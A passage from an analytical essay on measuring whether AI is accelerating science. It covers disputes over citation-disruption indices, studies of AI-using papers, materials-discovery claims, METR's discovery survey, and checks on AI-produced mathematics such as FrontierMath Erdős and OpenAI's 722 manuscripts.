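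In another study, Petersen and colleagues found that after controls the trend in disruption across 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 was no larger than noise. Researchers who defend the finding of a decline make two objections in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review that Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote. The study period begins after the steepest part of the decline, and the study excluded papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed disruptive work. But excluding papers with fewer than 10 references also removes faulty records, and the records are probably worst for the years of steepest decline. So the dispute depends largely on how far one trusts the data from before about 1990.

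Park and his co-authors answered Holst's group in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). According to Wu and colleagues, Park's group used the critics' own dataset, metric and regression and still found a significant decline, as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. With more than 20 million papers, almost any slope is statistically significant, so the argument depends on the size of the effect. The gap between average and Nobel-winning papers may not be large, because prize-winning papers can score below zero on this index, as Kohn and Sham's does.

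The missing references also weaken the finding that the number of highly disruptive works stayed constant. Papers with no recorded references all get the maximum disruption score, so a count of top-scoring papers may include many database errors. Readers who accept the criticism of the decline have the same reason to be cautious about the constant number.

### What a citation pattern can mean

Larrègue and Gingras mainly question whether citing a paper without its references shows that the paper overturned them, and better data would not settle this. Authors cite for many reasons, including to persuade readers, and no accepted theory explains their choices. A paper that only three others cite gets D = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33 if two of them cite none of its references, but this would not show that it caused a scientific revolution.

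Larrègue and Gingras criticised a 2026 article in *Science* by Cui and colleagues, which argued that scientists produce less disruptive work as they age and linked this to the end of mandatory retirement in the United States. Using the article's data, they labelled the countries that its chart had left unnamed. Iraq ranked first, with 57.5% of its papers scoring above zero, and Nigeria second, with 56%. India ranked 26th with 34.3% and China 66th with 26.9%. Researchers in Iraq, Nigeria and China have almost the same average career age, so age can't explain the difference. The ten highest-ranked countries averaged 2,608 authors each, while the ten lowest averaged 40,348.

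Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect referencing habits that have little to do with a paper's content, or a shift from international to local references. Results from Holst and colleagues suggest another possibility, that databases miss more of the references in papers from small research systems.

The ranking is a strong argument against using the index to compare countries. It is a weaker argument against comparisons within one field over time, where referencing habits differ less, though reference lists have grown longer there too. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which the index correlated with expert assessments, but Larrègue and Gingras cite a 2026 study in which disruption indices did not correlate with researchers' assessments of their own papers.

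### What 105 studies add

Wu and colleagues catalogued 105 studies with evidence on whether disruptiveness has changed over time, and the large majority report a decline. These studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The team found most of them by collecting works that cite any of four earlier articles, two of which Funk co-wrote. Many of the studies also calculate similar indices from overlapping databases. Twenty use Microsoft's academic database, so any gap in its old records could affect all twenty.

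Studies that don't use citations are more informative, because missing references can't affect them. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others found declines among car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró recordings and Japanese woodblock prints. The car and phone results are weak evidence about science, since a product type usually changes most when it is new. The patent result is more relevant and fits the reanalysis by Holst and colleagues, in which the decline for patents shrank but did not disappear. A fall in average disruptiveness is therefore better established for patents than for papers.

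Some of the exceptions involve AI. Wu and colleagues list one study that found AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and another that found the same for economics papers related to machine learning after 2010. But a third study on their list found a noticeable decline in disruptiveness over two decades across nearly all categories of AI patents.

### How much ground AI research covers

The largest study of AI's effect on breadth is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to early 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

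Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT to identify AI-using papers from their titles and abstracts. Experts then labelled a sample by hand, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. It classed 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as AI-augmented.

Adopters published 3.02 times as many papers a year as non-adopters and received 4.84 times as many citations. AI papers drew nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers. Adopters also became project leaders sooner, after an average of 7.33 years instead of 8.70.

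The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. The definition of an adopter may also inflate the gap, as in the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, because a scientist needs only one AI-augmented paper to qualify and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one.

The collective finding rests on a measure called knowledge extent. Hao and colleagues fed each paper's title and abstract to SPECTER 2.0, a model that turns scientific text into a list of 768 numbers. These numbers serve as coordinates, and papers on similar subjects get similar ones. The team then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from a field. Equal batches matter because a larger batch tends to spread further. For each batch they computed the average position, or centroid *c*, and took the distance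 from it to the furthest paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Because the formula uses a maximum, one unusual paper can change the result. If five papers lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, their centroid is 2 and their extent is 2. Moving the last paper to 14 changes the centroid to 4 and the extent to 10. Repeated draws reduce this problem but don't remove it, because every batch still has a furthest paper. Hao and colleagues also used entropy to measure how evenly the papers were distributed, and AI papers were more concentrated by that measure too.

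The 4.63% is the difference in topic coverage between a set of AI papers and a set of other papers. It is often read as a loss over time, and Hao and colleagues themselves write that AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics studied. But even if a thousand AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than a thousand others, the total range that science covers can still grow, unless AI draws people away from topics they would otherwise have studied. Some of the gap may also come from vocabulary, since abstracts that mention neural networks resemble each other even when one is about tumours and the other about earthquakes.

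Hao and colleagues also measured follow-on engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. With *n* citing papers there are at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such links, and engagement is the share that exist. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers. But the measure tends to fall as citations rise. If each citing paper cites two of the others, engagement is 40% with 11 citing papers (22 of 55 possible links) and 20% with 21 (42 of 210). AI papers attract more citations, so this could explain part of the 22% difference, unless the comparison holds the number of citations fixed.

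They interpret the low engagement as a sign that researchers crowd around popular problems without reading each other's work. In support, they report that the closest pairs of papers that cite the same work but not each other are 76.5% nearer in the embedding space than the closest pairs that do cite each other, which suggests duplicated research. But there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation link, and the closest pairs in a larger group are likely to be nearer regardless of how researchers behave.

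Most of this evidence predates language models. The generative AI period in the study runs only from 2023 to early 2025, and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of it preliminary, though its results agree with those from earlier periods. The most common methods in the whole dataset include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are decades old, and neural networks for images. The classifier also detects AI use only from a paper's title and abstract, so a chemist who uses a chatbot to draft papers and write code but never mentions it there counts as a non-adopter.

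### Novelty scores

Ding, Lawson and Shapira reach a more favourable result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (posted June 2026). They compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that did not, all from 2004 to 2024, and scored each paper on two kinds of novelty.

Recombinant novelty is high when a paper's reference list combines journals that other papers rarely cite together. Object novelty measures whether a paper's title or abstract contains a phrase that nobody had used before and that at least one later paper reused. Ding and colleagues combined novelty and citations into a measure they call creativity. They ranked each paper from 1 to 100 on both, averaged the two ranks, and labelled the top tenth highly creative. A very heavily cited paper can therefore qualify with only moderate novelty.

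AI papers were more likely than others to be rated highly creative on all four versions of the score. The difference is 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points in the abstract but 4.8 to 11.6 in the results. These figures adjust for a paper's field, year, number of authors and similar characteristics. Before adjustment, AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase (20.6% against 22.4%).

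The size of the advantage depends on how researchers used AI. Ding and colleagues separate papers that apply an existing AI model as a tool, papers that adapt a model to a problem in their field, and foundational papers that develop AI methods. The table gives each group's advantage over papers without AI, in percentage points. The creativity column is based on recombinant novelty and three years of citations.

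| Use of AI | Top-tenth recombinant novelty | New phrase that others reuse | Top-tenth citations after 3 years | High creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 19.1 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| Adaptation | 12.0 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Foundational | 10.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| All AI papers | 16.1 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 11.6 |

The largest number in the table is probably the least informative. Ding and colleagues warn that the recombinant advantage of tool papers may be partly, or even largely, mechanical. A cell biologist who uses image-recognition software has to cite both computer science and biology, so the paper combines journals that seldom appear together, even if the biology is routine. When the team excluded computer science papers, tool papers no longer led on recombinant creativity. The results for adaptation are more convincing, because a new phrase that other people reuse is some evidence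 of a new idea, though it may also be just the name of a new model.

### AI-assisted writing and disruption

Neither of these studies can detect a scientist who uses a language model only for writing. Yan and Ni (2026) try to do so in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*. They took about two million full-text papers published between 2021 and 2024 from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. They estimated what share of each text a language model had probably produced, using a word-frequency method similar to that of Kusumegi and colleagues. They measured disruption using the version of the index without R, with windows of 12, 18 and 24 months.

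The study compared each author with their own work in the same field in other years, which controls for stable differences between people. More machine-like text was associated with lower disruption in 2021, but the association was close to zero in 2022 and clearly positive in 2023 and 2024. Authors whose text became more machine-like from one year to the next also tended to see their disruption scores rise. If the share of machine-like text is measured from 0 to 1, as the units suggest, going from none to all corresponds to a rise of 0.151 in the disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1. An increase of 20 percentage points would then correspond to a rise of about 0.03.

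Before 2023, papers with more machine-like text drew on a much wider range of fields than other papers. By 2024, that gap had shrunk by about two-thirds. Yan and Ni suggest that AI may help authors combine sources within a familiar area without leading them to distant ones.

They stress that their study is observational and that the index describes the structure of citations, not the value of ideas. The 2021 results are also a reason for caution, because few scientists wrote with language models that year and the measure must have been picking up something else, such as a standardised human style. The measure may therefore reflect writing style in 2021 and language model use in 2024, which makes a change of sign between those years hard to interpret.

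The index could also rise without any new ideas. If language models lead authors to list fewer of the standard sources in their field, or to list references that the database can't match, later papers will have fewer chances to share a reference with those authors' papers. This lowers B and raises the index.

### Why the signs differ

These results are mostly compatible because Ding and colleagues measure how unusual a single paper is, while Hao and colleagues measure how widely a group of papers spreads. If 1,000 biologists each applied the same image-recognition model to a different tissue, each paper would combine two literatures that are rarely combined and would score high on recombinant novelty. But the papers would sit close together as a group, because they would share a method and ask similar questions. Hao and colleagues found a contrast of this kind in their data. An AI paper together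 with the papers that cite it covers 3.46% more ground than the equivalent group around a non-AI paper, even though AI papers as a set cover less.

The studies also define an AI paper differently. Hao and colleagues and Ding and colleagues look for AI as a research method, while Yan and Ni look for signs of AI use in the prose. Only the first two groups would count a paper on protein structures whose author built a neural network but wrote the text without AI.

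Ding and colleagues' creativity score is higher for papers with many citations, whereas *Breaking down the relationship between disruption scores and citation counts* finds that the most-cited papers in computer science and physics tend to be less disruptive. The citation advantage of AI papers is therefore not evidence that they displace earlier work. They may be cited more because they are useful or because AI is fashionable.

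### The last two years

A five-year disruption score requires five years of later papers, so in October 2026 complete scores exist only for work published by October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Scientific and Technological Developments in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a recent study of devices that connect brains to computers, reports scores only through 2020 for this reason.

Shorter windows give results sooner but make them less reliable. After 12 months many papers have only a few citations, and with three citing papers one author's choice of references can move the score from 0.33 to 1. Early citations also come mostly from people already working on the same problem, so they can't show whether a field later stops citing older work.

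Researchers can measure recombinant novelty as soon as a paper is published, because it uses the paper's reference list. The other parts of the creativity score take longer, because they depend on later papers reusing a new phrase or citing the work. Ding and colleagues therefore leave papers from 2022 onwards out of their three-year citation analysis. Their sample ends in 2024 and excludes preprints, and Hao and colleagues' data end in early 2025. None of the studies covers the 2026 surge in arXiv submissions or the work that researchers did with that year's far more capable models.

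By the time the data arrive, language models will have changed what the scores measure. If many authors ask the same few models to polish their abstracts, the wording may become more alike, and knowledge extent could shrink even if the range of topics stays the same. If the models tend to suggest well-known references, more papers will cite both a new result and its predecessors, and disruption scores will fall. A change in either trend after 2023 could therefore reflect new writing and citation habits, and researchers would need to compare a sample of papers by hand to check.

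## Counting validated discoveries

A count of validated discoveries depends much less on writing and citation habits because it includes only results that hold up when checked. To be useful, the count must also be limited to results worth having, not just true and new ones, since a computer can generate endless true and new but uninteresting statements about numbers. These checks take expert time, so good counts exist in only a few fields.

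### Who checks what

| Check | Mathematics | Materials science | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Referees read the proof, or a computer checks a formal version | A laboratory makes the material and examines its structure, ideally twice | Someone else reruns the program on the same hardware |
| Is it new? | Specialists search the literature | Chemists search databases of known crystals | Maintainers compare it with a public table of records |
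| Is it worth having? | Editors and people who curate problem lists judge its interest | Engineers find a use for its properties | Other programmers adopt it |

Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. Review by other mathematicians is slower but teaches people more. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on the company blog noze, OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, and nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, this time with Lean certificates. noze found that a file in that release listed its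 review status as "agent-reviewed", so people had yet to referee it.

Checking whether a result is new is harder to automate. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, corrected him, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is useful but adds nothing to public knowledge.

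There are also intermediate cases. Scientific American describes a 2026 result by OpenAI's model Astra whose key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Human mathematicians routinely combine known ideas, so the result is new, though less so than it first appeared.

Judgements of a discovery's worth depend on who makes them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has an editorial board of mathematicians sort a set of open problems into tiers of significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Two boards would probably rank the problems differently, but even a rough ranking is better than counting every solved problem equally.

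### More candidates, the same discoveries

Without these checks, a rise in positive results can be entirely spurious. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Their tests detect 80% of the true hypotheses (80% power), and 5% of the false ones also pass by chance, so they get 80 true positives and 45 false ones. Now suppose AI lets them test ten times as many hypotheses, but all the additional ones are false, so only 1% of the total are true. They still get 80 true positives, but the number of false positives rises to 495.

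| | 1,000 hypotheses, 10% true | 10,000 hypotheses, 1% true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 100 | 100 |
| True positives | 80 | 80 |
| False positives | 45 | 495 |
| All positives | 125 | 575 |
| Share of positives that are true | 64% | 14% |

The number of positive results rises from 125 to 575 without a single new discovery. In general, if a share π of hypotheses is true, the power is P and the false positive rate is α, the share of positives that are true is

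πP / (πP + (1 − π)α).

This is a simple version of the formula that John Ioannidis made famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005).

Repeating every positive result independently would remove most of the false positives. With the same power and false positive rate, it would leave 64 true and about 2 false findings in the first case, and 64 true and about 25 false in the second. But the first case needs 125 repeats, about two for each true finding that survives, while the second needs 575, about nine for each. If the field can run only 125 repeats and picks them at random, it confirms about 14 true findings in the second case instead of 64. More candidates can therefore reduce the rate of validated discovery.

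The example assumes that AI adds only bad hypotheses. If the extra 9,000 were as good as the first 1,000, true positives would rise tenfold, to 800. The effect of AI therefore depends on the quality of the additional candidates and the resources needed to check them. Mathematics, unlike most sciences, can bring α close to zero by requiring a Lean proof, so poor candidates waste computing time but rarely get counted.

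### Crystals predicted and crystals made

In materials science, the number of candidates can far exceed the number of discoveries. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. GNoME proposes structures, a neural network estimates their energy, and a quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising ones. A structure counts as stable if it could not lower its energy by separating into other known compounds.

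As GNoME found more structures, some of its earlier finds became unstable by comparison, and about 380,000 of the 2.2 million structures remained on the final list. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This is good evidence that the predictions are accurate, but weaker evidence of discovery by AI, because those chemists did not need GNoME to find the materials. The calculations also describe crystals at absolute zero and don't provide a way to make them, so a structure calculated to be stable may still be impossible to make.

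Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, reviewed the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. These criteria are almost the same as the three checks above. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They thought the method was promising but needed more input from people who make crystals.

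*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), published alongside the GNoME paper, seemed to close the gap between predicting materials and making them. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and software compared the X-ray pattern of each product with the pattern expected for the target. If too little of the target had formed, the system tried another recipe. The team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

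In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data for all 43 products the team had claimed, 41 from the main run and two more, and concluded that none was a new material. About two-thirds were probably known compounds with disordered elements. A prediction might put two metals in separate, regularly repeating positions, while in the real crystal they share the same positions at random. The two versions give similar X-ray patterns, and the software had accepted the ordered one.

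The A-Lab's robots made real powders, but critics dispute how the team identified them. The 17 days of work produced 41 discoveries by the team's analysis and none by the critics'. The critics also concluded that automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable enough to replace a crystallographer.

The same problem arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that designs crystals with requested properties. In January 2025 its developers reported that a laboratory had made one of its designs, TaCr₂O₆, and that its measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. Juelsholt (2025) argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the sample was a disordered compound known since 1972, which was also in MatterGen's training data. The design was a useful test of whether the model could hit a target, but by this account it was not a new material. The study that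 MIT disowned would have supplied the missing figures on what a company's chemists made and used, and without it the number of candidates in this field is known far better than the number of discoveries.

### Looking for a slope break

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure discovery across several fields in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published on 14 August 2026. METR defined a discovery as any advance in public knowledge, including a faster algorithm. It collected dated records of discoveries and looked for changes in the slope of the trends, taking January 2026 as the most likely point at which AI's effects might become visible.

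This design doesn't require deciding how much credit AI deserves for a result. If a mathematician uses a chatbot to find a lemma and never mentions the chatbot, the result still counts in the series. However, the series can't be used to determine what caused a break in its slope, and it omits discoveries that companies keep secret. METR also relied on AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warned that mistakes probably remained.

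METR found a sharp acceleration in reports of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no visible acceleration in optimisation. The evidence for mathematics came partly from lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve any of them.

| List | Entries | Solved before 2026 | Solved with AI in 2026, to mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28 | 12, the last in 1998 | 0 |
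| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The Open Problems Project (computational geometry) | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Ben Green's open problems | 101 | 13 | 2, one of them only in part |

The entry from Smale's list is the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. On Green's list, Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled Problem 44, and OpenAI's Astra settled half of Problem 100 by constructing a type of group that mathematicians had not known to exist.

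METR calls this weak evidence of acceleration, and a rough calculation supports that judgement. Green's list had 13 solutions in the seven years from 2019 to 2025, a rate of just over one per seven and a half months. This time there were three in seven and a half months, counting the half-solved problem and another that a human team resolved. If solutions arrive at random at the old rate, the chance of three or more in that time is about 11%. Problems on the other lists are solved even more slowly. Luck could explain this result, though the identity of the solvers makes it more striking.

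There are enough Erdős problems to give a smoother series, but the dates of their solutions are unreliable. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper that Bloom's site cites for it, although Bloom warns that the site does not record when people solved the problems. The reconstructed series accelerates in 2024 and again in 2026, when the number of solutions credited to AI rises sharply. METR has no good explanation for the 2024 acceleration. If something other than AI caused it, the same thing could also account for part of the 2026 acceleration.

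### Seven optimisation records

Progress in optimisation is easier to score than progress in mathematics because each optimisation problem has a number that people try to improve. METR followed seven of these problems.

| Series | What people try to improve | Recent history |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a set quality | Little progress from January to August 2025, regular progress since |
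| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | An AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23% |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial solver for planning problems | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public set of such problems | Most improvements came in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026 |
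| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed Wikipedia extract | No new record since October 2023 |
| Matrix multiplication | Best proven limit on how the work grows with matrix size | Six improvements since 2010, with a total gain of 0.0024 |

None of the series shows a clear change in slope like those in vulnerabilities or mathematics. AI made five of the contributions to nanoGPT, but together they account for a small share of the progress. Stockfish contributors credited a language model in only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

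Several of these series could hardly have shown an acceleration by August 2026. Gurobi publishes one release a year, and METR had none for 2026. The matrix multiplication limit last improved in 2024, and the Hutter Prize can go for years without a new record. Stockfish gives much stronger evidence, because testers play 20,000 games between each development version and the same older version. If AI had doubled the rate of improvement in chess programs, the Stockfish series should have begun to show it.

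METR was surprised. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. But a new record on a problem that few people have worked on may be weak evidence of what to expect on Stockfish or nanoGPT, where volunteers have been collecting improvements for years. The competitions in METR's table may be among the hardest places for a newcomer to find an improvement.

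### Four explanations for the differences

METR offers four possible explanations for why AI seems to accelerate some kinds of discovery and not others. One is that people may have spent far more on computing to find vulnerabilities than to improve chess programs. The nanoGPT series is some evidence that spending isn't the whole explanation. METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who said people had spent a great many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on nanoGPT without much to show for it.

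Another is that the tasks differ in how well they suit language models, either because companies have trained the models more heavily on some of them or because of how the problems are structured. Searching persistently through many combinations helps in finding a counterexample. A chess program that thousands of people have already tuned may have few easy improvements left.

Secrecy is a third possible explanation. Companies announce some internal gains, such as a 15% improvement in how efficiently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generates text, and may keep many more secret. None of METR's seven series includes the announced gains. Secrecy could matter a great deal in AI research, where a better training method is a commercial advantage. It doesn't explain Stockfish well, since nobody has much reason to hide a better chess program.

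METR's last candidate is data quality. If a field's records of discovery are patchy, a real acceleration will look smaller than it is. METR adds that problems where a single number can measure progress can usually be tested with few resources. The survey therefore leaves out most of biology, chemistry and physics, where peers judge results qualitatively. Checking results also takes the most resources in these fields, so the survey may overstate AI's effect on science.

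METR hoped to examine these explanations in a follow-up. Giving the same model the same budget in each field would separate the effect of spending from the effect of difficulty, at least for problems that a computer can check.

### Sixty-eight problems at a fixed price

Epoch AI ran part of that experiment for mathematics. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom's site listed 1,217 problems, and 652 were still open. Bloom picked 68 that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Each had to be hard enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal.

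AI companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely say how many they tried, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this "a numerator without a denominator", and the project was a response to it. In Epoch's test, every model got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and no human guidance. It had to produce a Lean proof that the conjecture was true or false, and a separate program checked that the proof addressed exactly the original statement.

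GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, counting the failures. OpenAI reported that the computing needed to find the ten results it released in August would cost roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. The two figures are hard to compare because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other problems the company tried.

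Epoch then gave Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, and it resolved three further problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. In one of the three problems, which dates back to 1931, Erdős asked how large the numbers in a set must be if every possible selection from it has a different sum. The powers of two have this property, and Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that no set could do better by more than a constant factor.

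The repeated attempts also show how much chance matters. Astra solved one problem in six of six attempts, but two others in only one of three attempts each. In 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems, it solved none. A single run can therefore understate what a model can do, and a company that reports only successes will overstate the model's reliability.

The need for a formal proof also lowers the scores. The original disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof depended on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model could have a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

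### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the published results into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The number of manuscripts is therefore nearly double the number of distinct advances claimed. If each family corresponds to one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems.

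OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs or correct statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors. The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum because nobody could have read the rest by then.

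Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expected some proofs without a Lean check to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some unformalised results might have problems. The advisory group of mathematicians that the company consulted spoke of solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but did not endorse them.

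Earlier experience suggests that confidence is a poor substitute for checking. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge, whose organisers knew the answers but had not published them. After expert feedback, the company thought at least five of its proofs were probably right. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts had found an error in another proof the company had been confident about. In the challenge's second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees per submission. At two referees per paper, OpenAI's release would need more than 1,400 referee reports.

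Manuscripts that are hard to read also take more work to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the manuscripts were "AI slop". According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than he was used to, and Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era.

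It is also unclear how many of the results pass the third check. Several mathematicians suggested that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. A problem that a model invents and then solves may be interesting, but it was never on anyone's list of problems to solve, so solving it is a different kind of achievement from solving one that people had tried for decades. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The release gave the number of problems attempted, which is more than earlier announcements gave, but that number doesn't show which kinds of problem the model failed to solve.

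When a paper comes with a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the code proves what the paper claims. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't match. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. If so, the result is true, but the paper's argument still needs to be checked separately.

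On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results. It published the text of two, but is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. One of the published results would overturn the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. According to Inc. Russia, its checkers include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. The arrangements for checking are better than they were for the October release, but in a careful count, all three results would remain candidates until the checkers have finished.

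### Fixed lists and growing lists

The clearest sign of acceleration in mathematics comes from Epoch's list, because Bloom fixed it before most of the solutions existed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them solved at once by OpenAI's October release. Before 2026, a little under 2% of the problems on Green's list were solved each year. At that pace, about one of Epoch's 68 problems would be solved in ten months, so luck is very unlikely to explain 17 solutions in about two months. METR's cautious August verdict on mathematics therefore looks too low by the end of October, at least for problems like those Erdős posed.

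That comparison works only because the list is fixed. Bloom's full site keeps changing, and on a growing list the number of solutions can rise because people add problems, even if nobody solves them faster. New entries may also be easier than old ones. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Some of those problems had stayed open mainly because nobody had tried them.

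Even the number of solutions can be ambiguous. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. These nine statements came from seven problems, but only four of the problems were unambiguously solved, because some statements covered just one part or variant of a problem. An announcement could fairly report nine, seven or four. Epoch's list has a similar weakness, because seven of its problems concern Sidon sets, in which all the sums of pairs are different, and a single insight might solve several of them.

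Fixed lists have the opposite bias. People solve the easy problems first, so the rate of solutions falls even if solvers stay equally capable. Suppose a list has 30 easy problems and 30 hard ones, and each year people solve a fifth of the remaining easy problems and 2% of the remaining hard ones. They would solve between six and seven problems in the first year and only about three in the fifth. The Open Problems Project shows a similar pattern, with 13 solutions by 2010 and four since. On such a list, a steady rate may be a sign that solvers are getting better.

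When a new model first attempts a backlog of old problems, it can quickly solve all those within its reach, and the number of new solutions then falls until a better model arrives. A graph of solutions would show a spike instead of a lasting rise in the discovery rate, an effect that forecasters have modeled. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that by the end of 2026 AI would have solved about 99% of the questions then open. By the end of October, AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems on Epoch's list, or 25%. The remaining 51 are probably harder on average, so a steady flow of solutions to them over the next year would be better evidence of acceleration than the first burst.

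## Time from question to result

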